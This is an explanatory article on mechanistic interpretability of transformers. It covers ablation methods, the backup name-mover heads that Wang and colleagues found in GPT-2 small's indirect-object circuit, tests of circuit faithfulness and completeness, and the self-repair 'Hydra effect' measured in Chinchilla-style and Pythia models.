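# Backup attention heads, self-repair and multiple valid circuits in transformers

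## Transformer components, ablation and what counts as a circuit

A transformer is the type of neural network used in almost all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of the network produce a given behaviour, and by what steps. In their basic experiment, called ablation, they switch off one part and see whether the behaviour persists, much as neuroscientists do in lesion studies.

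The experiment is less conclusive than it looks, because other parts of the network sometimes make up for the loss. Self-repair is any change in later parts that offsets the damage. A backup component contributes little in the intact model and more once the primary component, which normally produces the behaviour, is removed. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) came across a now well-known case, the backup name-mover heads of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. If a behaviour persists without the parts that normally produce it, it is hard to say which parts an explanation should name, and two quite different lists may both look right. Stating this problem exactly requires defining the parts and what it means to switch one off.

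### The output as a sum of contributions

A transformer first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then reads from these vectors and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far.

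A layer has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, which run in parallel. A head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and it does two separable things: it assigns weights to the earlier positions, and it determines what to carry over from them. The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at one position without looking at the others. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so 144 heads in all. Writing r for the stream, a for the summed output of a layer's heads and m for the output of its MLP, layer l does this:

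r_l = r_(l−1) + a_l + m_l, with r_0 equal to the embedding e.

At the end the model normalises the stream: it divides the vector by a number σ that measures its size, and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed learned weight. It then compares the result with one stored vector per vocabulary token. Each comparison yields a score, the logit, and a standard function (softmax) turns the logits into probabilities. If u_t is the stored vector for token t with the learned weights multiplied in, then

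logit(t) = (1/σ) · (e + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_L + m_L) · u_t.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) use this form to split a logit into one term per layer, with σ held at its value from the run under study. The same step splits a_l into one term per head. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts an average and adds a constant, but the logit can still be written as a sum.

Most experiments on backups concern a choice between two tokens, so the usual measure is the logit difference, or margin, which is the logit of the correct token minus that of a specific wrong one. Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the text introduces two people and then has one of them give something to the other. If the text first mentions Mary and John and later breaks off at "John gave a drink to", the correct continuation is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John".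 Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small has a mean margin of 3.56 and gives the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A margin of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Each head at the last position makes a positive or negative contribution to the margin, and these contributions add together.

The sum describes one run of the model but does not predict the effect of changing a term, for two reasons. Removing a component changes the size of the stream and therefore σ, which rescales all the other terms. More importantly, later components compute their outputs from a stream that earlier ones have written to, so their terms can change as well.

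### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate a component, a researcher overwrites its output in the middle of a run. The choice of replacement decides what information disappears.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This also removes any part of the output that is the same on every input, which later components may rely on as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and suspected this was the reason.

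Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. If a head always outputs some name, its mean output still carries the information that it is a name, but not which name. The choice of reference set therefore matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts that used the IOI sentence templates with three unrelated names, because one name occurs twice in every IOI prompt and averaging over those would have preserved that clue. They averaged within each template so that the grammatical role of each position stayed fixed.

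Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, which removes whatever information differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes the information about which landmark it is and leaves the rest. Patching in activations from the Italian version of the prompt changes the language and may leave the factual recall untouched. Overwriting activations in a normal run with ones from a corrupted prompt is also called noising. Denoising does the reverse, putting normal activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour.

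Mean and resample ablation measure slightly different things. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with an average vector that perhaps no real prompt would produce. Resample ablation uses only outputs that occur naturally, and the researcher averages the effects afterwards. This makes individual results noisier. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 other prompts for each ablation and still saw wide variation between them.

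The effect of the choice of ablation is clearest in a model whose workings are known beforehand. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied a tiny transformer that a compiler had built from a written program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy, so under resampling the connection does not count. Earlier work had scored three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resampling, and they seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the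 same ablation for the methods and the reference circuit, and had every method work on connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They conclude that a set of prompts does not define a task until the ablation is also specified, which seems hard to avoid.

### Direct and total effect

There are two ways to ask how much a component matters, and self-repair drives them apart. Let x be the prompt, Y(x) the margin, Z the component's output, and V the outputs of all the other components, with v(x) their values in the normal run. The expression do(Z = z′), from the theory of causal models, means that the researcher forces Z to the value z′. Following McGrath and colleagues:

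Total effect = Y(x | do(Z = z′)) − Y(x)

Direct effect = Y(x | do(Z = z′, V = v(x))) − Y(x)

The total effect includes any changes the ablation causes in later parts of the model. To measure the direct effect, we hold everything else at its original value, so only the component's own term in the sum changes. With σ fixed, we can compute the direct effect on the margin without a second run as (1/σ) · (z′ − z) · (u_correct − u_wrong), where z is the component's normal output.

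An invented model has an early head A, a later head B, and a remainder that never changes. The entries are contributions to the margin with σ fixed, and the ablation sets A's output to zero.

| Run | Head A | Head B | Remainder | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| A at zero, B at its original value | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A at zero, B free to respond | 0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 |

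The direct effect of ablating A is −2.0 and the total effect is −0.8, so head B has made up 1.2 of the 2.0 lost, or 60%. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would rank A as a minor part, although it supplies more than half of the intact margin. The total effect can also be larger in size than the direct effect. If B's contribution dropped to zero without A's output, the total effect would be −2.5. Components at earlier token positions are an extreme case. They have no direct effect on the final prediction, since only attention heads carry information between positions, yet the prediction may depend on them entirely.

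A total effect near zero is therefore ambiguous. The component may do nothing, a later part of the model may replace it when it is ablated, or a later part may cancel its contribution even when nothing is ablated, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. A large direct effect rules out the first explanation. Distinguishing the other two requires comparing the later terms in the intact and ablated runs.

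Not all studies measure "direct effect" the same way. Wang and colleagues' path patching freezes the other attention heads but lets the MLPs recompute, so it counts a change that reaches the output through an MLP as direct. The stricter definition above excludes such changes.

### Circuits and the three tests

A researcher can draw the whole model M as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges connect one component's output to another's input. Every output stays in the residual stream, so a component can feed any later component, not just the next one. A circuit C is a subgraph proposed to produce a particular behaviour. Running a circuit on its own means running the full model with everything outside C ablated. The circuit that Wang and colleagues propose for IOI contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, at particular token positions. They did not ablate the MLPs, so their circuit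 consists only of heads, in a model whose MLPs all still run.

They also set out three tests. Let F(C) be the average margin over the task's prompts when the circuit runs alone, F(M) the average margin of the full model, and C ∖ K the circuit with a set of parts K also removed.

**Faithfulness** means that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. For the IOI circuit the gap is 0.46 against a full margin of 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the performance, but this result depends on how the ablation is done. Miller and colleagues repeated the measurement and found that resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and that ablating edges instead of whole nodes gave much higher ones. The variant closest to the original hypothesis, which ablates edges at specific token positions, had a median well above 100%. Scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a good average can hide many poor matches.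 In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a final set of 189 heads also does better alone than the intact model, under both resample and mean ablation. The absolute value in the formula correctly counts this as a mismatch, because a circuit that outperforms its model lacks something that normally lowers the model's performance.

**Completeness** requires |F(C ∖ K) − F(M ∖ K)| to be small for every subset K of C. In other words, the circuit and the full model should still agree after the same parts are removed from both. If the model still performs the task and the circuit does not, the model contains something relevant that the circuit omits, such as backup components. Completeness can't be tested in full on a circuit of any real size, since 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues instead tried random subsets, whole classes of heads with the same function,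 and subsets chosen by a greedy search to maximize the mismatch. Passing these tests shows only that no subset with a large mismatch has been found.

Newer papers sometimes use "completeness" in a narrower sense. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablate the whole circuit and check whether performance falls to the level it has with every node ablated. This is only the K = C case of the original test. It can detect a backup outside the circuit, but it doesn't cover smaller subsets of the circuit.

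**Minimality** requires that for each part v of C there is a set K of other parts such that removing v after K has a large effect, measured by |F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|. K is removed first because of redundancy. Removing a part that has a working substitute may have no effect on its own, but a clear effect once the substitute is also gone. Wang and colleagues found an effect of at least 1% of the full margin for every head in their circuit, which is a low threshold.

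A circuit that passes the minimality test of Wang and colleagues need not be the smallest one that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines stricter notions. A locally minimal circuit fails if any single part is removed, though it may still work if several are removed at once. A cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit. A circuit that contains both a component and a full backup for it can pass the test of Wang and colleagues, but it is not locally minimal.

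### When two circuits pass

None of this guarantees that a task has only one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines circuit non-uniqueness as the existence of two different circuits that both match the model on a task to within a set tolerance, and calls it strong when the two overlap little. Overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number in either circuit, so it runs from 0 to 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that Méloux and colleagues enumerated the candidate circuits in very small networks trained on Boolean functions and found several with zero error.

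Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, applied two automatic search methods to the same tasks in five larger language models. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average component overlap of only 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. But each circuit consisted of the components its method scored highest, so the low overlap between methods may be partly due to one method scoring components poorly.

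Strictly applied, completeness should rule out two faithful circuits with no components in common. If K is the whole first circuit, removing it leaves nothing of that circuit, but the full model still contains the second, which can do the task alone. The scores then diverge and the first circuit fails, unless the model's remaining components interfere. In practice, searches over K are partial, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that much of the literature tests only whether a circuit is sufficient. Wang and colleagues want an explanation to include both of two parallel routes because the model uses both, but it is less clear how to treat a backup that the intact model hardly uses. Testing each circuit separately can also mislead, because running one alone means ablating everything else, and that ablation may itself activate the backups that make the circuit work. If two circuits that share little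 both pass, it is therefore unclear whether each is a correct explanation, only their union is, or neither is.

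## Backup name-mover heads in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tried to fully explain one behaviour in a real language model, which raised the question of which heads an explanation should include. They chose the IOI task because it occurs in natural English and a simple procedure can solve it. They found the backup heads late in the work, while checking whether they had missed anything.

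In a typical prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the giver's name occurs twice and the recipient's name once. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 English first names, varying whether the recipient or the giver was named first. GPT-2 small gives the recipient's name an average probability of 49%.

Three steps are enough to choose between the two names:

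1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that the 26 heads of their circuit carry out this procedure, and they sort the heads into seven classes. They write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6, counting both layers and heads from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a word to the position after it |
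| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Contribute to the answer after the name movers are gone |

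The abstract on the ICLR 2023 page for Wang and colleagues' paper gives 28 heads in seven classes, but the full text gives 26, which matches the sum of the heads in each class.

### From the repeated name to the answer

The duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads detect the repeat indirectly. A previous token head has already copied information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went", and an induction head attends from the second "John" to "went". Both routes leave a signal at the second "John" that the name is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads move this signal to the last position, where it causes the name movers to attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

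The signal has two parts, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first occurred. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing the outputs of the S-inhibition heads with outputs from altered prompts. In some of these prompts the two names had swapped places, and in others random names stood in for the originals. A simple formula fits the resulting margins with an average error of 7% of the normal margin:

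margin ≈ 2.31 · p + 0.99 · t

Here p is 1 if the position information is correct and −1 if it points to the wrong name. The value of t is 1 if the information about the name itself is correct, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. So GPT-2 small rules out "John" mostly by position. With both parts reversed, the measured margin was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it normally prefers "Mary".

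The three-step procedure also implies that the model should make errors when the recipient's name occurs twice as well, because step 2 then no longer singles out one name. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final one. The model then gave the giver's name a higher probability than the recipient's on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned the giver instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the change. This result supports the general picture, although Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have come up with such prompts without knowing the circuit.

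### Path patching

To find the heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. It measures how much one head, the sender, affects a chosen later point, the receiver, without passing through other attention heads. It takes four runs:

1. Run the model on an IOI prompt and save every head's output.
2. Run it on a matching prompt with three unrelated names and save those outputs too.
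3. Run the IOI prompt again. Give the sender its output from the three-name prompt, hold every other head at its value from the first run, and let the MLPs recompute. Save what arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the IOI prompt once more, insert the saved value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and compare the margin with the original.

They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. To find the heads that affect the output directly, they used the end of the residual stream at the last position as the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the margin a lot, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it a lot.

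Wang and colleagues examined the name movers' behaviour separately, because a large effect doesn't show what a head does. The name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the recipient's name. The more a head attended to a name, the more it raised that name's score. Wang and colleagues also took the residual stream at a name's position and computed what each head would output if it attended only there. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20% for the average head.

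The negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower those names' scores, so in the intact model they work against the correct answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads hedge the prediction, which would limit the training penalty for confident mistakes. Later work explains their behavior as copy suppression, in which they lower the score of a word that earlier parts of the model already predict.

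The next step was to make the name movers the receiver and find which heads affect what they attend to. This identified the S-inhibition heads, and repeating the procedure identified the earlier classes. However, the method adds a head to the circuit only if that head affects the output, or a head already in the circuit, while the rest of the model is intact. It therefore misses any head that becomes important only after another one fails, however many prompts the researcher averages over.

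### Removing all three name movers

Most of the classes contain several heads that seem to do the same job, so Wang and colleagues suspected that they might have missed some copies of the name movers. They removed all three known name movers at once by mean ablation, and the margin fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4. The three heads' combined total effect is therefore close to zero, although they had the largest positive direct effects of any heads in the model.

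Repeating the path patching with the name movers still knocked out showed what had made up for the loss. Several heads that had made small positive contributions were now the main contributors. The two negative heads also worked against the answer less than before, and one of them, 10.7, now had a positive effect. Some of the self-repair therefore came from weaker opposition, which requires no backup component.

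The eight backup name movers come from this second round of path patching. Wang and colleagues kept every head that raised the margin by more than 2% and did not already belong to another class. This rule excluded the S-inhibition heads, which also had a positive direct effect after the knockout but already had a place in the circuit. They call the 2% cut-off arbitrary and report that the exact choice of backups has little effect on the circuit's behavior, so the number eight is not very significant. Researchers measured the backups again in 2026.

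What had these eight heads been doing while the name movers were working? There was no single pattern:

- Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resembled name movers, both in what they attended to and in how they affected the scores.
- Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both, so they did little to separate them.
- Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and favoured that name, which is the wrong answer.
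- Head 9.7 attended to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying that name, but the appendix says that it writes negatively.

The two descriptions of head 9.7 imply opposite effects on the margin. Copying "John" would lower the margin, while reducing John's score, as the appendix describes, would raise it. In the experiment below, removing 9.7 lowered the margin, which fits the appendix better.

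The order of the layers also limits which of the eight backup heads can act as substitutes. All heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them has added to it. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and one layer before 10.0, so removing the name movers cannot change their output. Their measured effect can still change, because the final normalisation rescales it and because path patching includes what later MLPs do with a head's output, but they cannot take over a removed head's job, as the word "backup" suggests they do. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, but not of 10.0. Only 11.2 and 11.9 can respond to the loss of all three, because they are in a later layer.

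One further set of numbers gives an idea of how much the backups matter. As part of the minimality test, Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone and removed heads from it one after another:

| Head removed (earlier ones stay out) | Class | Circuit's margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.62 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.26 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 1.91 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 2.11 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 1.88 |
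| 10.6 | Backup | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | Backup | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | Backup | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | Backup | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | Backup | 0.81 |

Removing the third name mover raised the margin, apparently because later heads more than compensated for the loss. Removing six backups then lowered the margin by 1.30, compared with 0.51 for the three name movers. The name movers were removed first, while their substitutes were still available, and the backups were removed when few substitutes were left, so the larger drop does not mean that the backups are more important in the intact model. The largest single drop among the backups, 0.42, came from head 11.2, which had favoured the wrong name before the knockout and seems to have switched to favouring the correct one. Heads 9.0 and 11.9, which Wang and colleagues tested with other sets removed, made a difference of only 0.04 each.

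These figures are a rough guide, because their starting point of 2.62 doesn't match the margin of 3.10 implied by the paper's main faithfulness result.

### A less complete circuit that scores better

To see what the three tests add, Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a naive one made up of the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate token heads. The naive circuit has 13 heads, half as many as the full circuit, and includes no backup or negative heads.

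| | Full circuit | Naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 26 | 13 |
| Gap to the full model's margin of 3.56 | 0.46 | about 0.1 |
| Whole classes of heads removed | Close match to the model | Large mismatch |
| Sets found by greedy search removed | Mismatch of up to 3.09 | Similarly large mismatch |

The naive circuit scores better on faithfulness than the full circuit because its margin is closer to the model's, even though it omits heads known to be involved. The removal experiments suggest why. Without its two negative heads, the full circuit has a margin of 4.07, well above the model's. Omitting negative heads therefore raises the margin, while omitting the backups and the weaker induction and duplicate token heads lowers it. The naive circuit omits both groups, and the two errors seem to cancel, which an average margin can't distinguish from a real match.

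The ranking is also fragile. The difference between the two gaps is 0.36, or about 10 percentage points of the model's margin, and minor choices of method can shift a faithfulness score by more than that. Miller and colleagues, who cite the same 87% for the published version, found higher scores for prompts that name the giver first. Scores also rose with the number of prompts used to compute the means for ablation. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives a substantially higher result than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing one average margin by the other.

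In a post on the same work, Miller and colleagues report that they could reproduce the 87% with averages over only about four prompts. They suspect that averages over so few prompts still carry traces of particular names, which push the model towards particular wrong answers. Their much higher scores came from ablating connections, which is a stricter test because ablating whole heads leaves in place connections outside the proposed circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers.

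Removing whole classes of heads separates the two circuits much more clearly. Without the name movers, the full model keeps 95% of its margin. The full circuit stays close to the model because it still has its backups, while the naive circuit has no heads left whose function is to output a name, and its margin falls far below the model's. Including the backups therefore greatly improves predictions of what the model does after an ablation, though it makes little difference for the intact model on these prompts. Despite its good score, the naive circuit would mislead a researcher who wants to know whether switching off certain heads will stop a behaviour.

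The full circuit also fails to match the model when certain sets of heads are removed. Wang and colleagues searched for such sets with a greedy procedure. At each step, they drew ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and removed the one whose removal changed the circuit's margin most. They ran this ten times and kept the sets with the largest mismatch between circuit and model. The worst mismatch was 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal margin, and the naive circuit did about as badly in its own search. As they describe it, the procedure chooses heads by their effect on the circuit and compares the circuit with the model only afterwards, so worse sets may exist.

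These sets mix heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them. They list four sets for the full circuit, one of which consists of heads 9.9, 9.6, 5.8, 5.5 and 2.2. Each set contains at least one induction head and one previous token head, and one set contains no name movers. Four sets are weak evidence, but they suggest that the circuit is also missing something that helps detect the repeated name. Adding the eight backups repaired the one failure that Wang and colleagues had found by knocking out a class they understood.

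Variengien, a co-author of the paper, later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method than the original faithfulness test. It follows whole paths through the model instead of single heads and replaces everything off those paths with values from other prompts. The original test lets a name mover receive correct information from an induction head along routes outside the circuit, and causal scrubbing blocks those routes. The results somewhat lowered Variengien's confidence in the explanation, but not enough to make him strongly question the paper's claims.

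### Dropout as an explanation

Wang and colleagues suggested that GPT-2 small might have heads that step in for others because of dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each step. Because the network must still predict well without those activations, dropout could encourage it to spread important work over several components. They did not test this hypothesis, and they wrote that both the reason for the compensation and its mechanism were still unclear.

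"Interpretability in the Wild" mentions another possible explanation for the backup heads in a footnote. Training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant parts, but parts with different jobs can look redundant on a narrow set of prompts. IOI prompts are a tiny fraction of what GPT-2 small saw in training. Two heads might copy different kinds of words in ordinary text but both copy names on IOI prompts.

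Some evidence suggests that GPT-2 models reuse copying heads across tasks. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, each repeated once. Most of the name movers and backups helped to predict the next token in the repeated part, so they are evidently general copying heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared IOI with a task where the model names the colour of an object from a short list. In GPT-2 medium, a larger model, the two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads, including most of the heads that copy the answer. This reuse explains why a model has many heads that can copy a name, but not why some of them contribute more when others are missing.

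Early evidence from GPT-Neo, a model of the same size that was thought to have been trained without dropout, counts against dropout as the whole cause of backup behavior. In the comments on *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, a recorded discussion with three of the paper's authors, one commenter described testing four heads in GPT-Neo's layer 6 on repeated random sequences. Removing head 6.1 made the predictions worse, while removing 6.0, 6.6 and 6.11 made them better. With 6.1 already gone, however, removing the other three made the predictions worse. These three heads had changed from harmful to useful, much as 10.7 did in GPT-2 small. The commenter thought that compensation still occurs without dropout, but less strongly. This is an informal result on a different task, and other commenters considered GPT-Neo an unusual model.

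It was also unclear how far the IOI findings would carry over to other models. Merullo and colleagues found the same kinds of heads in GPT-2 medium, but its negative head, 19.1, behaves differently. It attends only to the second mention of the giver and lowers that name's score, which helps the correct answer. It has the largest direct effect on the margin of any head in that model. In GPT-2 small, the negative heads attend to all the names and hurt the answer. Since a class of heads can change its role between two models of the same family, there is little reason to expect the particular backup heads in GPT-2 small to recur in other models.

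The knockout shows that, on one task in one small model, the heads with the largest direct effects can be almost dispensable. Wang and colleagues did not determine whether this happens beyond what they called their special case, or whether dropout causes it. McGrath and colleagues studied both questions in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

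## The Hydra effect in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model

McGrath and colleagues began studying self-repair while trying to automate ablation studies. They wanted a program to remove one part of a model after another, which led them to look at how the rest of the network changes after each removal. Their 32-layer model follows the design and training recipe of Chinchilla, a language model from Google DeepMind, but has 7 billion parameters and a correspondingly smaller training set.

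The prompts give a subject and a relation and leave the model to complete the fact. For example, "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" should continue with "baseball". They come from Counterfact, a dataset that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. (The Hydra paper credits it to Wang and colleagues by mistake.)

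McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts. These are probably the Counterfact prompts that GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, completes correctly, since Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) report the same number of those in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*. They judged that 510 of them probably rest on shortcuts, such as guessing a person's nationality from their name, and that 365 concern facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. The experiment may therefore involve a good deal of educated guessing, although McGrath and colleagues describe it as factual recall.

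*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* takes the logit of the token the intact model ranks first and subtracts the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Unlike the margin, this measure does not involve a particular wrong answer. Below, a layer's direct effect means its contribution to this measure, which is positive if the layer supports the top token.

### A total effect smaller than the direct effect

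McGrath and colleagues compared the direct effect of each attention layer and MLP with its total effect, measured as the fall in the top token's logit when that layer was ablated. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer should also damage later layers that depend on its output.

For most layers and prompts, the opposite was true. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect, and the two were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. Something after the ablated layer was making up for the loss. To find it, they measured every layer's contribution again after the ablation:

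1. Run the model on a prompt and record the direct effect of each attention layer and each MLP at the last token position.
2. Run it again, replacing the output of one whole attention layer at that position with its output on a different prompt.
3. Let all later layers recompute, and record their direct effects again.
4. Repeat with replacements from 15 prompts and average the results.

*The Hydra Effect* uses resampling rather than zero ablation, partly because the model never had a layer's output set to zero during training. Ablating a layer cannot affect earlier layers, and it reduces that layer's own contribution to roughly zero. Any change in later layers is a response to the ablation.

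### More from attention, less opposition from MLPs

Two kinds of response appeared. In the paper's examples, including one where attention layer 18 is ablated, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name is loose, because sometimes only one head grows and the model usually still loses something.

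The other response came from the MLPs. In the intact model, many late MLPs lower the logit of the top token, which is a form of erasure. After the ablation, they lowered it less. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports a related pattern in individual neurons. In all the models it covers, neurons that suppress tokens are densest in the final layers, and they may, among other things, reduce confidence in the top token.

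A toy model shows why the two responses are easy to confuse. An early component writes x, which normally equals some value u, and a later component writes f, so the output is y = x + f. Two choices of f make the total effect of ablating x exactly zero:

- **Erasure:** f = −x
- **Self-repair:** f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With u = 2, the numbers are:

| | Early component x | Later component f | Output y |
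|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, x set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, x set to 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

"Self-repair" here means only that a later component takes over after an ablation. In a wider sense, it could mean any change that offsets a loss, including the end of erasure. But the early component's role in the intact model differs between the two cases, since it produces the whole output before a takeover and has no effect on the output under erasure.

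### How much of the loss comes back

To measure both responses together, McGrath and colleagues add up the changes in all later layers. Let a_l and m_l be the attention and MLP outputs of layer l, d(·) a direct effect in the intact model, and d_k(·) the same quantity after the ablation of attention layer k. The compensatory effect is

CE(k) = Σ_(l>k) [d_k(a_l) − d(a_l)] + Σ_(l≥k) [d_k(m_l) − d(m_l)].

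The second sum starts at layer k itself because that layer's MLP comes after its attention stage. When the ablated part is an MLP, both sums start at the next layer.

For each layer, they then fitted a straight line across the 1,209 prompts, relating the compensatory effect to the ablated layer's direct effect. The slope gives the typical share of the lost direct effect that compensation restores. The variance explained measures how closely the prompts follow the line, so it can be high even when compensation is small.

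There was little relation in the early layers, because they have almost no direct effect, even though ablating them does a lot of damage. The last layers have few layers after them to compensate. The fit was good in the layers between, and best at layer 23, where compensation explained 92% of the variance. The slope was below one at every layer past layer 13, so compensation did not fully offset the loss. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the loss.

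Suppose a layer contributes 2.0 logits to the top token. If later layers restore 70% of this, or 1.4, when the layer is ablated, the measured drop in the logit is only 0.6. Another layer that contributes 0.8 and gets no compensation would show a drop of 0.8. A program that ranks layers by total effect would place the second layer above the first, although it contributes less than half as much. McGrath and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that compensation is usually incomplete, since automated ablation can then still detect a signal.

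The interpretation of the 0.6-logit drop depends on where the other 1.4 logits come from. If a later attention layer writes 1.4 more after the ablation, the first layer did supply 2.0 logits of the intact output, and the ablation understates its role. If late MLPs were already removing 1.4 in the intact model, only 0.6 of what the layer wrote reached the output, and the ablation fairly measures its net contribution. The 70% figure combines these two cases.

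When the ablated layer is early, changes in later attention layers contribute more to the response than changes in the MLPs. By layer 22 the MLP changes predict the response better, and at layer 23 they account for almost all of it. Hardly any other attention layer compensates at that depth, so the 92% that McGrath and colleagues attribute to the Hydra effect is better evidence for erasure than for backups.

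Nor does the 70% carry over to other models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ran a similar test on the IOI task in six sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the correct name, removing enough of them in each model to cause a direct loss of about 0.8 logits of margin. The last column follows from their measurements:

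| Pythia model | Direct loss | Measured loss | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative loss means that the margin rose. The 6.9B Pythia model is about as large as the Chinchilla model but restored only about a third of the loss. The two experiments differ in task, measure and type of ablation, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the models. Within the Pythia results, though, only model size varies, and the share restored drops sharply between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

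Part of the reason seems to be that the larger models have less suppression to remove. The heads that suppress the correct name subtract about 1.1 logits in the intact 410M model, but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The 12B model still has backup responses. When Gupta and colleagues held the responding heads at their normal outputs, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. They suggest that the responses of many heads partly cancel in the larger models, but they have not tested this.

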